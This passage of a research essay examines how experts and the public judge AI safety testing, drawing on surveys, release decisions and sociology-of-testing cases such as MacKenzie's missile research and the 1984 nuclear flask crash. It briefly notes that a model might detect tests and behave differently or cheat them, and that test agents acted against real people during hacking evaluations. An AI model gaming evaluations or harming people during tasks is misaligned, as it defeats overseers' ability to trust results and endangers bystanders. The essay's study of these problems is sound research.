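Despite these limits, evaluators still consider testing useful. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports, citing a government department's accounts, that Britain's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. If developers fixed them, the public was never exposed to them. The number doesn't show what share of all vulnerabilities the institute found or how serious they were, but it is good evidence that tests find vulnerabilities developers have missed.

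Tests have also changed how companies release their models:

| When | What testing or assessment suggested | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, several companies | New models might help novices develop biological weapons | Released them with extra safeguards |
| April 2026, Claude Mythos | It could find and exploit flaws in widely used software | Limited it to vetted partners working on defence |
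| September 2026, GPT-6 Astra | It reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking | Strengthened its protections, then released it |

In the 2025 cases, according to Bengio and colleagues, the companies acted because their tests "could not rule out" that the models would give novices meaningful help. The companies hadn't shown that the models were dangerous, but they treated an unclear result as a reason for caution. If a developer follows that rule, a test can be worth running even if it doesn't prove that a model is safe.

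Claude Mythos is the clearest case of a company holding back a product because of what it could do. Anthropic knew about the danger before general release, and the restriction gave defenders time to fix their software. Nobody can measure how many attacks this prevented, because nobody knows what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone.

GPT-6 Astra shows that a very alarming test result does not always stop a release. It was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level, and the company responded by strengthening its protections against harmful hacking, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). A limited group of organisations got access first, with paying ChatGPT users due to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). That delay would have given outsiders little time to find problems.

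Once OpenAI had decided to release a model with such abilities, public safety depended largely on the new protections. A few clear successes are enough to show that a model can hack, but showing that its protections work is harder because testers would have to establish that attackers won't find a way around them. Tests are therefore more convincing as evidence of a danger than as evidence that a company has dealt with it.

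There is also little evidence of how well this process works in practice. Bengio and colleagues say that without more incident reporting and monitoring, it is difficult to know how far current practices reduce risk. Companies can point to flaws they fixed, but outsiders would also need to know how often models that passed their tests later caused harm.

### Surveys that asked experts and the public the same questions

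Two Pew Research Center surveys come closest to a fair comparison between experts and the public, because Pew asked both groups identical questions. In August 2024, it surveyed 5,410 randomly recruited American adults. Between August and October, it surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, whom it found among the authors and presenters at 21 conferences. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) describes these methods. The detailed results on regulation come from a chapter titled *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025).

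The second, older comparison comes from MITRE (2023), a non-profit that does research for the US government. The Harris Poll surveyed 2,050 adults for MITRE in November 2022. A separate survey in October covered 200 "tech experts", who worked in technology, followed its news and belonged to its associations, but didn't necessarily work on AI.

| Question | Public | Experts | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
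| Pew: little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% | Trust in the government |
| Pew: little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% | Trust in companies |
| Pew: more worried about too little regulation than too much | About 60% | 56% | Views on regulation |
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% | General worry about AI |
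| MITRE: today's AI is safe and secure | 48% | 66% | Perceived risk |
| MITRE: AI should be regulated to protect consumers | 82% | 91% | Support for regulation |
| MITRE: industry should invest more in AI assurance | 70% | 92% | Support for more checks |

None of these questions measures confidence in testing. The last comes closest, since "assurance" covers testing and other ways of checking that a system works as it should. But respondents might want more investment either because they think the checks work or because they think the existing ones are poor. Many members of the public may not have known the term, which could explain part of the 22-point gap. MITRE develops AI testing tools, so it has a stake in the subject.

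At least 58% (66 + 92 − 100) of the tech experts both thought AI was safe and wanted industry to spend more on assurance. Gallup's survey also found people who trusted AI but wanted rules, so believing a technology is safe evidently doesn't stop people from wanting it checked.

Pew found that the public was 36 points more likely than experts to be mainly concerned about AI, yet the two groups differed by only about four points on whether regulation would go too far or not far enough. Knowing that experts are more optimistic about AI would have been almost no help in predicting their views on regulation, and it may be no more help in predicting their views on tests.

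Experts also disagree with each other. In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in business. This gap is much larger than the one between experts as a whole and the public.

Both surveys are old for a fast-moving subject. MITRE's first results date from just before ChatGPT's release, and by July 2023 only 39% of the public considered AI safe and secure, according to MITRE's *Public Trust in AI Technology Declines Amid Release of Consumer AI Tools* (2023). Pew surveyed its experts before evaluation awareness became a common concern, and neither survey separated out the people who evaluate models.

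### How far the comparison goes

The evidence on public and expert views comes from very different sources. Hou and colleagues asked 815 members of the public how far testing can prevent various problems, and the average answer was probably "to a moderate extent". The evidence from experts consists of surveys about what companies should do and published statements about what tests can miss. The expert risk estimates that Noetel cites don't help compare the two groups, because they concern the danger from AI, not the quality of the tests.

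In their statements, evaluators such as the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and developers such as OpenAI, don't present a passed test as proof that a model is safe. People who believe it is proof therefore have more confidence in testing than these organisations do.

But an evaluator could accept every limit described above and still think that testing prevents most serious harm, because it finds the worst flaws and companies usually fix them. Another could accept the same limits and think testing prevents very little. The first would be more confident than the average participant in the study by Hou and colleagues, and the second would be less confident. Official statements can't show which view is more common, especially since organisations usually choose cautious wording that all their staff can accept.

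The two groups may also be thinking of different tests, because Hou and colleagues did not define "testing" for their participants. Testers can be very good at measuring how often a chatbot invents facts and much worse at predicting whether criminals will get past its safeguards. A single rating of "AI testing" from either group would hide that difference.

Nobody has asked AI experts and the public the same questions about testing, so it is unknown whether the public expects more or less from the tests than experts do. A direct comparison would be easy to run. Researchers could describe exactly which tests they mean, then give evaluators and other AI researchers the six questions that Hou and colleagues asked the public. They could also ask both groups how many of 100 serious flaws a month of outside testing would find. If evaluators said 70 and the public said 40, the public would be underestimating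 the tests by the evaluators' standard.

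## Why insiders and outsiders may differ in their confidence

Since the 1980s, sociologists have studied why some people believe a test result and others don't. Using examples such as missiles, nuclear fuel and aircraft, they found that the people who run a test are often less sure of what it shows than the people who rely on it. The evidence on AI testing fits parts of this account and contradicts others, but nobody has yet asked the questions needed to test the account properly.

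### The certainty trough

For his book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed people who had designed and tested the guidance systems of American nuclear missiles. The United States tested these missiles by firing them from California towards Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, and measuring how far from the target they landed. In a war, the missiles would have flown north over the Arctic. Nobody could be certain they would be as accurate on that route, and how much this worried people depended on their relation to the missiles. The third column below adds the closest equivalents in AI testing.

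| Position | Missiles | AI testing | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces the test results | Guidance engineers | Evaluators | High |
| Relies on the results and is committed to the technology | Officers in charge of missile programmes | Executives, and officials who cite tests in defence of a policy | Low |
| Distrusts the institution or prefers a rival technology | Supporters of manned bombers | People who distrust AI companies | High |

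MacKenzie's *The Certainty Trough* (1998) describes a pattern in which military officers running a missile programme are more certain of the missile's accuracy than either the engineers who build it or the critics who want the money spent on bombers. The engineers know which assumptions went into an accuracy figure, while the officers see only the figure and have a programme to run. The critics have a strong reason to look for weaknesses. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough because the officers, as the middle group, form a dip on a graph of uncertainty. It differs from the more obvious expectation that people closest to a technology trust it most and people who know nothing about it are afraid.

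AI evaluators fit the first row because they stress how much a clean result leaves uncertain. The second row is harder to check. MacKenzie's middle group relies on the test results, not just on the product, as an insurer would if it used system cards to set its prices. Just Capital found that people who use AI every day were more likely than other adults to say that careful evaluation would raise their trust. That doesn't by itself place them in the middle group, since someone who uses a chatbot to write emails has probably never seen a system card.

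In MITRE's survey, tech experts were more likely than the public to consider AI safe. But the survey had no separate group of evaluators, so it can't show whether they are more or less confident than other tech experts.

If the third row is right, people who distrust AI companies should doubt the tests. Most Americans have little trust in the leaders of these companies, yet participants in the study by Hou and colleagues gave testing a middling score rather than a very low one, which counts somewhat against the prediction. A better check would be whether the most distrustful participants gave the lowest scores, but the study doesn't report this.

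MacKenzie's graph also measures how certain people are, which is different from how well they think tests work. One person may be quite sure that tests catch half of all serious problems, while another guesses half with no confidence. Both would choose "to a moderate extent" in a survey, so the existing data on the public can't show whether there is a trough, or where it is.

### How results get simpler as they travel

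Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, give two reasons why people outside a scientific dispute become certain sooner than the scientists in it. The scientists keep hearing counter-arguments, while everyone else learns about the work from colleagues, journals and news reports, which have to simplify it. Small doubts also matter less to people who must act on a result, because they must either fund a project or not. For example, an AI evaluator might write 40 pages of caveats, but the official who reads them still has to decide whether to object to a release.

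Collins sums this up as "distance lends enchantment", but he explains in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* that distance can also make science look decisively wrong. Enchantment alone should leave the public more impressed by AI tests than evaluators are, which doesn't seem to fit the lukewarm average in the study by Hou and colleagues. That average could, however, hide strong opinions in both directions.

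Collins and Evans also say that enchantment fails when people who normally see only finished science come across a field whose experts are still arguing. These people expect a firm answer and lose confidence when they don't find one. Experts are still arguing about AI testing. The drop in confidence in testing after people read the articles on AI's dangers fits this prediction, because the articles contained warnings from researchers and an argument that a model could cheat its tests.

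The drop is weak evidence for the certainty trough, because the trough can explain it in two opposite ways. Readers may have learned from the articles some of what evaluators know, and so come to share insiders' doubts. Or the articles may have made them distrust the whole industry, as alienated outsiders do.

Insiders are also not always the best judges of their own work. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and found that they were sometimes worse than some users at spotting their models' shortcomings. It was also hard to separate producers of knowledge from users, because scientists at several places had built parts of each model. The same difficulty arises in AI, where a developer trains a model, tests it, relies on the results and sells the product, so its staff may belong to both of the first two rows. They can also miss faults that outside testers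 find.

### From the test to real use

The sociologist Trevor Pinch argued in *"Testing—One, Two, Three … Testing!"* (1993) that a test result says nothing about real use until somebody judges that the two are similar in the ways that matter. The argument from a test to a safe product therefore has two premises:

1. The system behaved safely in the test.
2. Real use is similar enough to the test.

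A critic can fully accept the first premise and still reject the second. A more precise score won't settle that disagreement. Someone could run a more realistic test, but the critic can then ask whether it is similar enough.

If Pinch is right, informed critics of AI tests will dispute the scores less than the tests' resemblance to real use. Evaluators' own statements fit this well, since many of their caveats concern tools, users and situations that the tests left out. AI evaluators also face a problem that MacKenzie's missile engineers did not, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

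Pinch's argument also implies that people should lose confidence when they hear a good reason to reject the second premise, even if the scores stay the same. The drop that Hou and colleagues found is consistent with this, but the articles in their study also alarmed people about AI in general. Pollsters asking about required testing haven't presented the argument to respondents.

People who share the same doubts about a test can want different things done about it. A reading response published by MIT OpenCourseWare quotes MacKenzie on how people used doubts about missile accuracy to argue for manned bombers, for cancelling the MX missile and for larger warheads. Doubts about AI tests could similarly lead one person to conclude that companies should stop building more powerful models, another that the law should demand better tests, and a third that required tests are a waste of money. This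 fits the polls, in which many people support required testing although the average person probably expects only moderate results from it.

### A train crash staged for the public

In *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity* (1988), Harry Collins distinguished experiments from displays. Nobody knows in advance how an experiment will turn out, and specialists may argue for years about what the result means. Organisers stage a display to convince an audience of something, already confident of the outcome. Outsiders can easily mistake a display for an experiment.

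Collins's best-known example is a British train crash. The Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran the power stations of England and Wales, moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in thick steel containers called flasks. It had relied mainly on tests of scale models to show that the flasks met international rules. Critics asked whether a full-size flask would behave like a model, according to The Railway Magazine's *When British Railways deliberately crashed a train*. In March 1984 the board therefore dropped a full-size flask nine metres onto a solid target, and the flask passed the test easily.

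That answered the question about models but did not show whether a drop is like a rail accident. *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (Central Electricity Generating Board, 1984), the board's own papers for the crash, says the international tests "make no attempt at reproducing real accidents". The rules use simple tests that the engineers who wrote them considered as damaging as an extremely severe accident. To believe the tests were that damaging, a member of the public had to trust the engineers' judgement.

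On 17 July 1984 the board laid the same 48-tonne flask across a test track in Leicestershire and ran a locomotive with three carriages into it at about 100 miles an hour. Guests watched from stands, with box lunches and a running commentary, and millions saw the crash on television. The flask held. It had been under a pressure of 100 pounds per square inch and lost only 0.29, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *A look back at 1984 U.K. spent fuel flask test* (2020). The board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, told the cameras that people who still had doubts were "not going to be convinced by anything", a remark that Collins and Pinch (2002) quote in *Crash!*

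By Collins's definition the crash was a display, and the board more or less agreed, telling guests in its brochure that it was "not essentially a scientific or engineering exercise". Computer studies and model tests had already convinced the engineers that the flask would survive. They expected a high-speed train to hit it with about half the peak force of the nine-metre drop.

This seems surprising, because the train was carrying far more energy. Its 239 tonnes were moving at about 45 metres per second, while the flask in the drop test weighed 48 tonnes and fell nine metres:

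- Train: ½ × 239,000 kg × (45 m/s)² ≈ 240 million joules
- Drop: 48,000 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 9 m ≈ 4 million joules

A locomotive crumples when it hits a flask, which spreads the blow over a longer time, while the target in the drop test barely gave way. The drop test was less spectacular, but it subjected the flask to a higher peak force. People remember the crash, though Tso, Vince and Young (2007) note in *SMASH HIT ! MAGNOX LESSON FOR TODAY* that it was only one part of a larger and less well-remembered programme.

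Television viewers who saw the wrecked train and intact flask also had no easy way to judge how far the result applied to other flasks and accidents. An engineer could weigh how the test differed from those cases. The board tested an unused flask of its latest design, which was replacing an older one, and filled it with steel bars instead of fuel. It also removed the wheel assemblies from the wagon beneath the flask. There was no fire after the crash, although the international rules require engineers to consider an impact followed by half an hour at 800°C. However, the pressure inside the flask was more than 30 times what the board had measured after a typical journey, which made the test harder to pass.

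A display can also go wrong. In December 1984, American officials crashed a remotely controlled airliner in the California desert, partly to show that a fuel additive could prevent a fireball. The plane came down at an awkward angle and burst into flames. Some specialists still thought the additive had helped, so the intended display became an experiment with a disputed result.

### Are AI test results displays?

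Published AI tests are usually somewhere between the two. A developer may not know how a new model will score, but it knows by the time it publishes, and it generally chooses which results to put in the announcement. We can ask whether the developer would have published a bad result. OpenAI did publish its finding that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, and a company would be unlikely to stage that result to reassure people. A high score for resisting misuse in a product announcement looks much more like a display.

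If displays work mainly on outsiders, such announcements should raise public confidence more than evaluators' confidence. Nobody has compared the two groups, but the study by Hou and colleagues allows a rough check of the effect on the public. Its articles on language models included an OpenAI announcement with a good safety score, and its articles on recommendation systems did not. Confidence rose by an average of about 0.22 points in the language-model groups and 0.15 in the other two neutral groups. The difference is in the predicted direction but small enough to be due to chance.

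The experiments on labels fit the idea better. In Pfeuffer's study, people trusted products with a green label even though a computer had assigned the colours at random. Driverless cars are evidence against the idea, because most Americans are still unwilling to ride in one after hundreds of millions of miles on public roads. Marshall's assumption that seeing a test succeed will convince people seems too simple, at least when most of them learn the result as a statistic.

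### Tests carried out on society

In *Put to the Test*, Marres and Stark (2020) argue that sociologists have paid too much attention to whether people accept a test's result. They want sociologists to also study the effects of the test itself, especially when it takes place among people who never agreed to take part. Their main historical example is nuclear testing. When the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico in 1945, the army monitored radiation on the ground up to 200 miles away. Weeks later, photographic film at Kodak in New York State began to fog. A company physicist traced the cause to packaging made from contaminated corn husks from a farm in Indiana, about 1,300 miles from the explosion.

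Other people then began studying the effects of the nuclear tests. From 1958, scientists and residents in St. Louis collected children's baby teeth, almost 15,000 in the first year. They found that children born in 1954 had four times as much radioactive strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1951. Marres and Stark credit the survey with helping to bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The bombs may have worked exactly as their designers predicted, but parents were worried about what the fallout was doing to their children.

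Applied to AI, this argument implies that a good result by the tester's own standards often won't settle the matter for the people affected, who may be asking a different question. Driverless cars are consistent with this. Sociology Lens' *Put to the test* describes research by Marres on street trials in London, Coventry and Milton Keynes. Marres argues that such trials test society as well as the vehicles. A company may want to know how often its cars crash, while residents wonder what will happen to taxi drivers or whether anyone asked their permission.

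Releasing a chatbot is in some ways like running a street trial, since developers learn a great deal from how millions of people use it. People can avoid using the chatbot, but they can't opt out of its effects on their job or their hospital's security. Even testing before release can affect outsiders, as it did when the AI Security Institute's agents acted against real people during hacking tests. However, nobody seems to have asked the public whether a new model feels like an experiment on them, or whether this affects their confidence in the earlier tests.

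### Simpler explanations

Many people know almost nothing about AI tests, and someone with no opinion may choose the middle answer because it seems safe. This could explain the public's lukewarm view of testing without a theory about social distance. It would also explain why a few pages of reading easily changed people's answers in the experiment by Hou and colleagues, and it is probably the best explanation of the existing data. If it were the whole explanation, people's answers would move steadily closer to those of evaluators as they learned more. Under the certainty trough, people who know a fair amount and depend on the results would instead be surer than both evaluators and distrustful outsiders.

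Trust in institutions could also explain much of the difference. Whether people believe what the government and large companies say about AI may depend on how much they trust those institutions. Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals worked mainly on people who trusted the issuer, which supports this. But researchers have mostly measured trust in AI or in those who control it, not whether trust predicts belief in the tests.

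Insiders and outsiders may be answering different questions. If they picture different tests, or understand "prevent" differently, their answers can differ even though they don't disagree about any particular test. Any comparison of evaluators' published caveats with a public survey has this weakness.

### A survey that could separate the explanations

Researchers would need to ask four groups the same questions: evaluators, people who rely on their results, other AI researchers, and a probability sample of the public. The second group could include officials, insurers and managers who buy AI systems. Everyone would read a description of the same test, such as one in which outside experts spend a month trying to get a model's help with a biological weapon.

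Respondents would then estimate how many of 100 serious flaws the test would find, and give the lowest and highest numbers they consider plausible. The estimate measures how effective they believe the test is, and the width of the range measures how uncertain they are. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator answers 60 with a range of 40 to 80, an official answers 80 with a range of 75 to 85, and a distrustful outsider answers 30 with a range of 5 to 65. The official's range is the narrowest, as in MacKenzie's trough.

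The survey would also need a short quiz on AI testing and questions about trust in unrelated institutions, such as the aviation regulator. A random half of each group would see only the words "AI safety testing" instead of the full description. The explanations would then predict different results:

| Explanation | What the survey should find |
|---|---|
| Certainty trough | People who rely on the results give the narrowest ranges, even compared with others who have similar quiz scores |
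| Lack of knowledge | Estimates move steadily towards those of evaluators as quiz scores rise |
| General trust in institutions | Most differences disappear among people who trust the aviation regulator equally |
| Different understandings of the question | The groups differ much more when they see only the three words |

More than one of these explanations could be true, and the same survey could measure how much each contributes without being very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two groups, researchers need about 16 × (*s* ÷ *d*)² people in each, where *s* is the standard deviation of the answers. If the widths of people's ranges have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 10-point difference takes 16 × 2.5², or 100 people per group. Finding 100 evaluators would be the hardest part, since even the broader expert survey by Schuett and colleagues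 included only about 50 people.

People who become evaluators may have been cautious to begin with. An experiment could avoid this problem by giving some members of the public a one-line summary of a test and others the testers' notes, including failed attempts and disagreements. Both groups would see the same final result. If the people who read the notes gave wider ranges in their estimates, seeing how the test works would itself have made them less certain.
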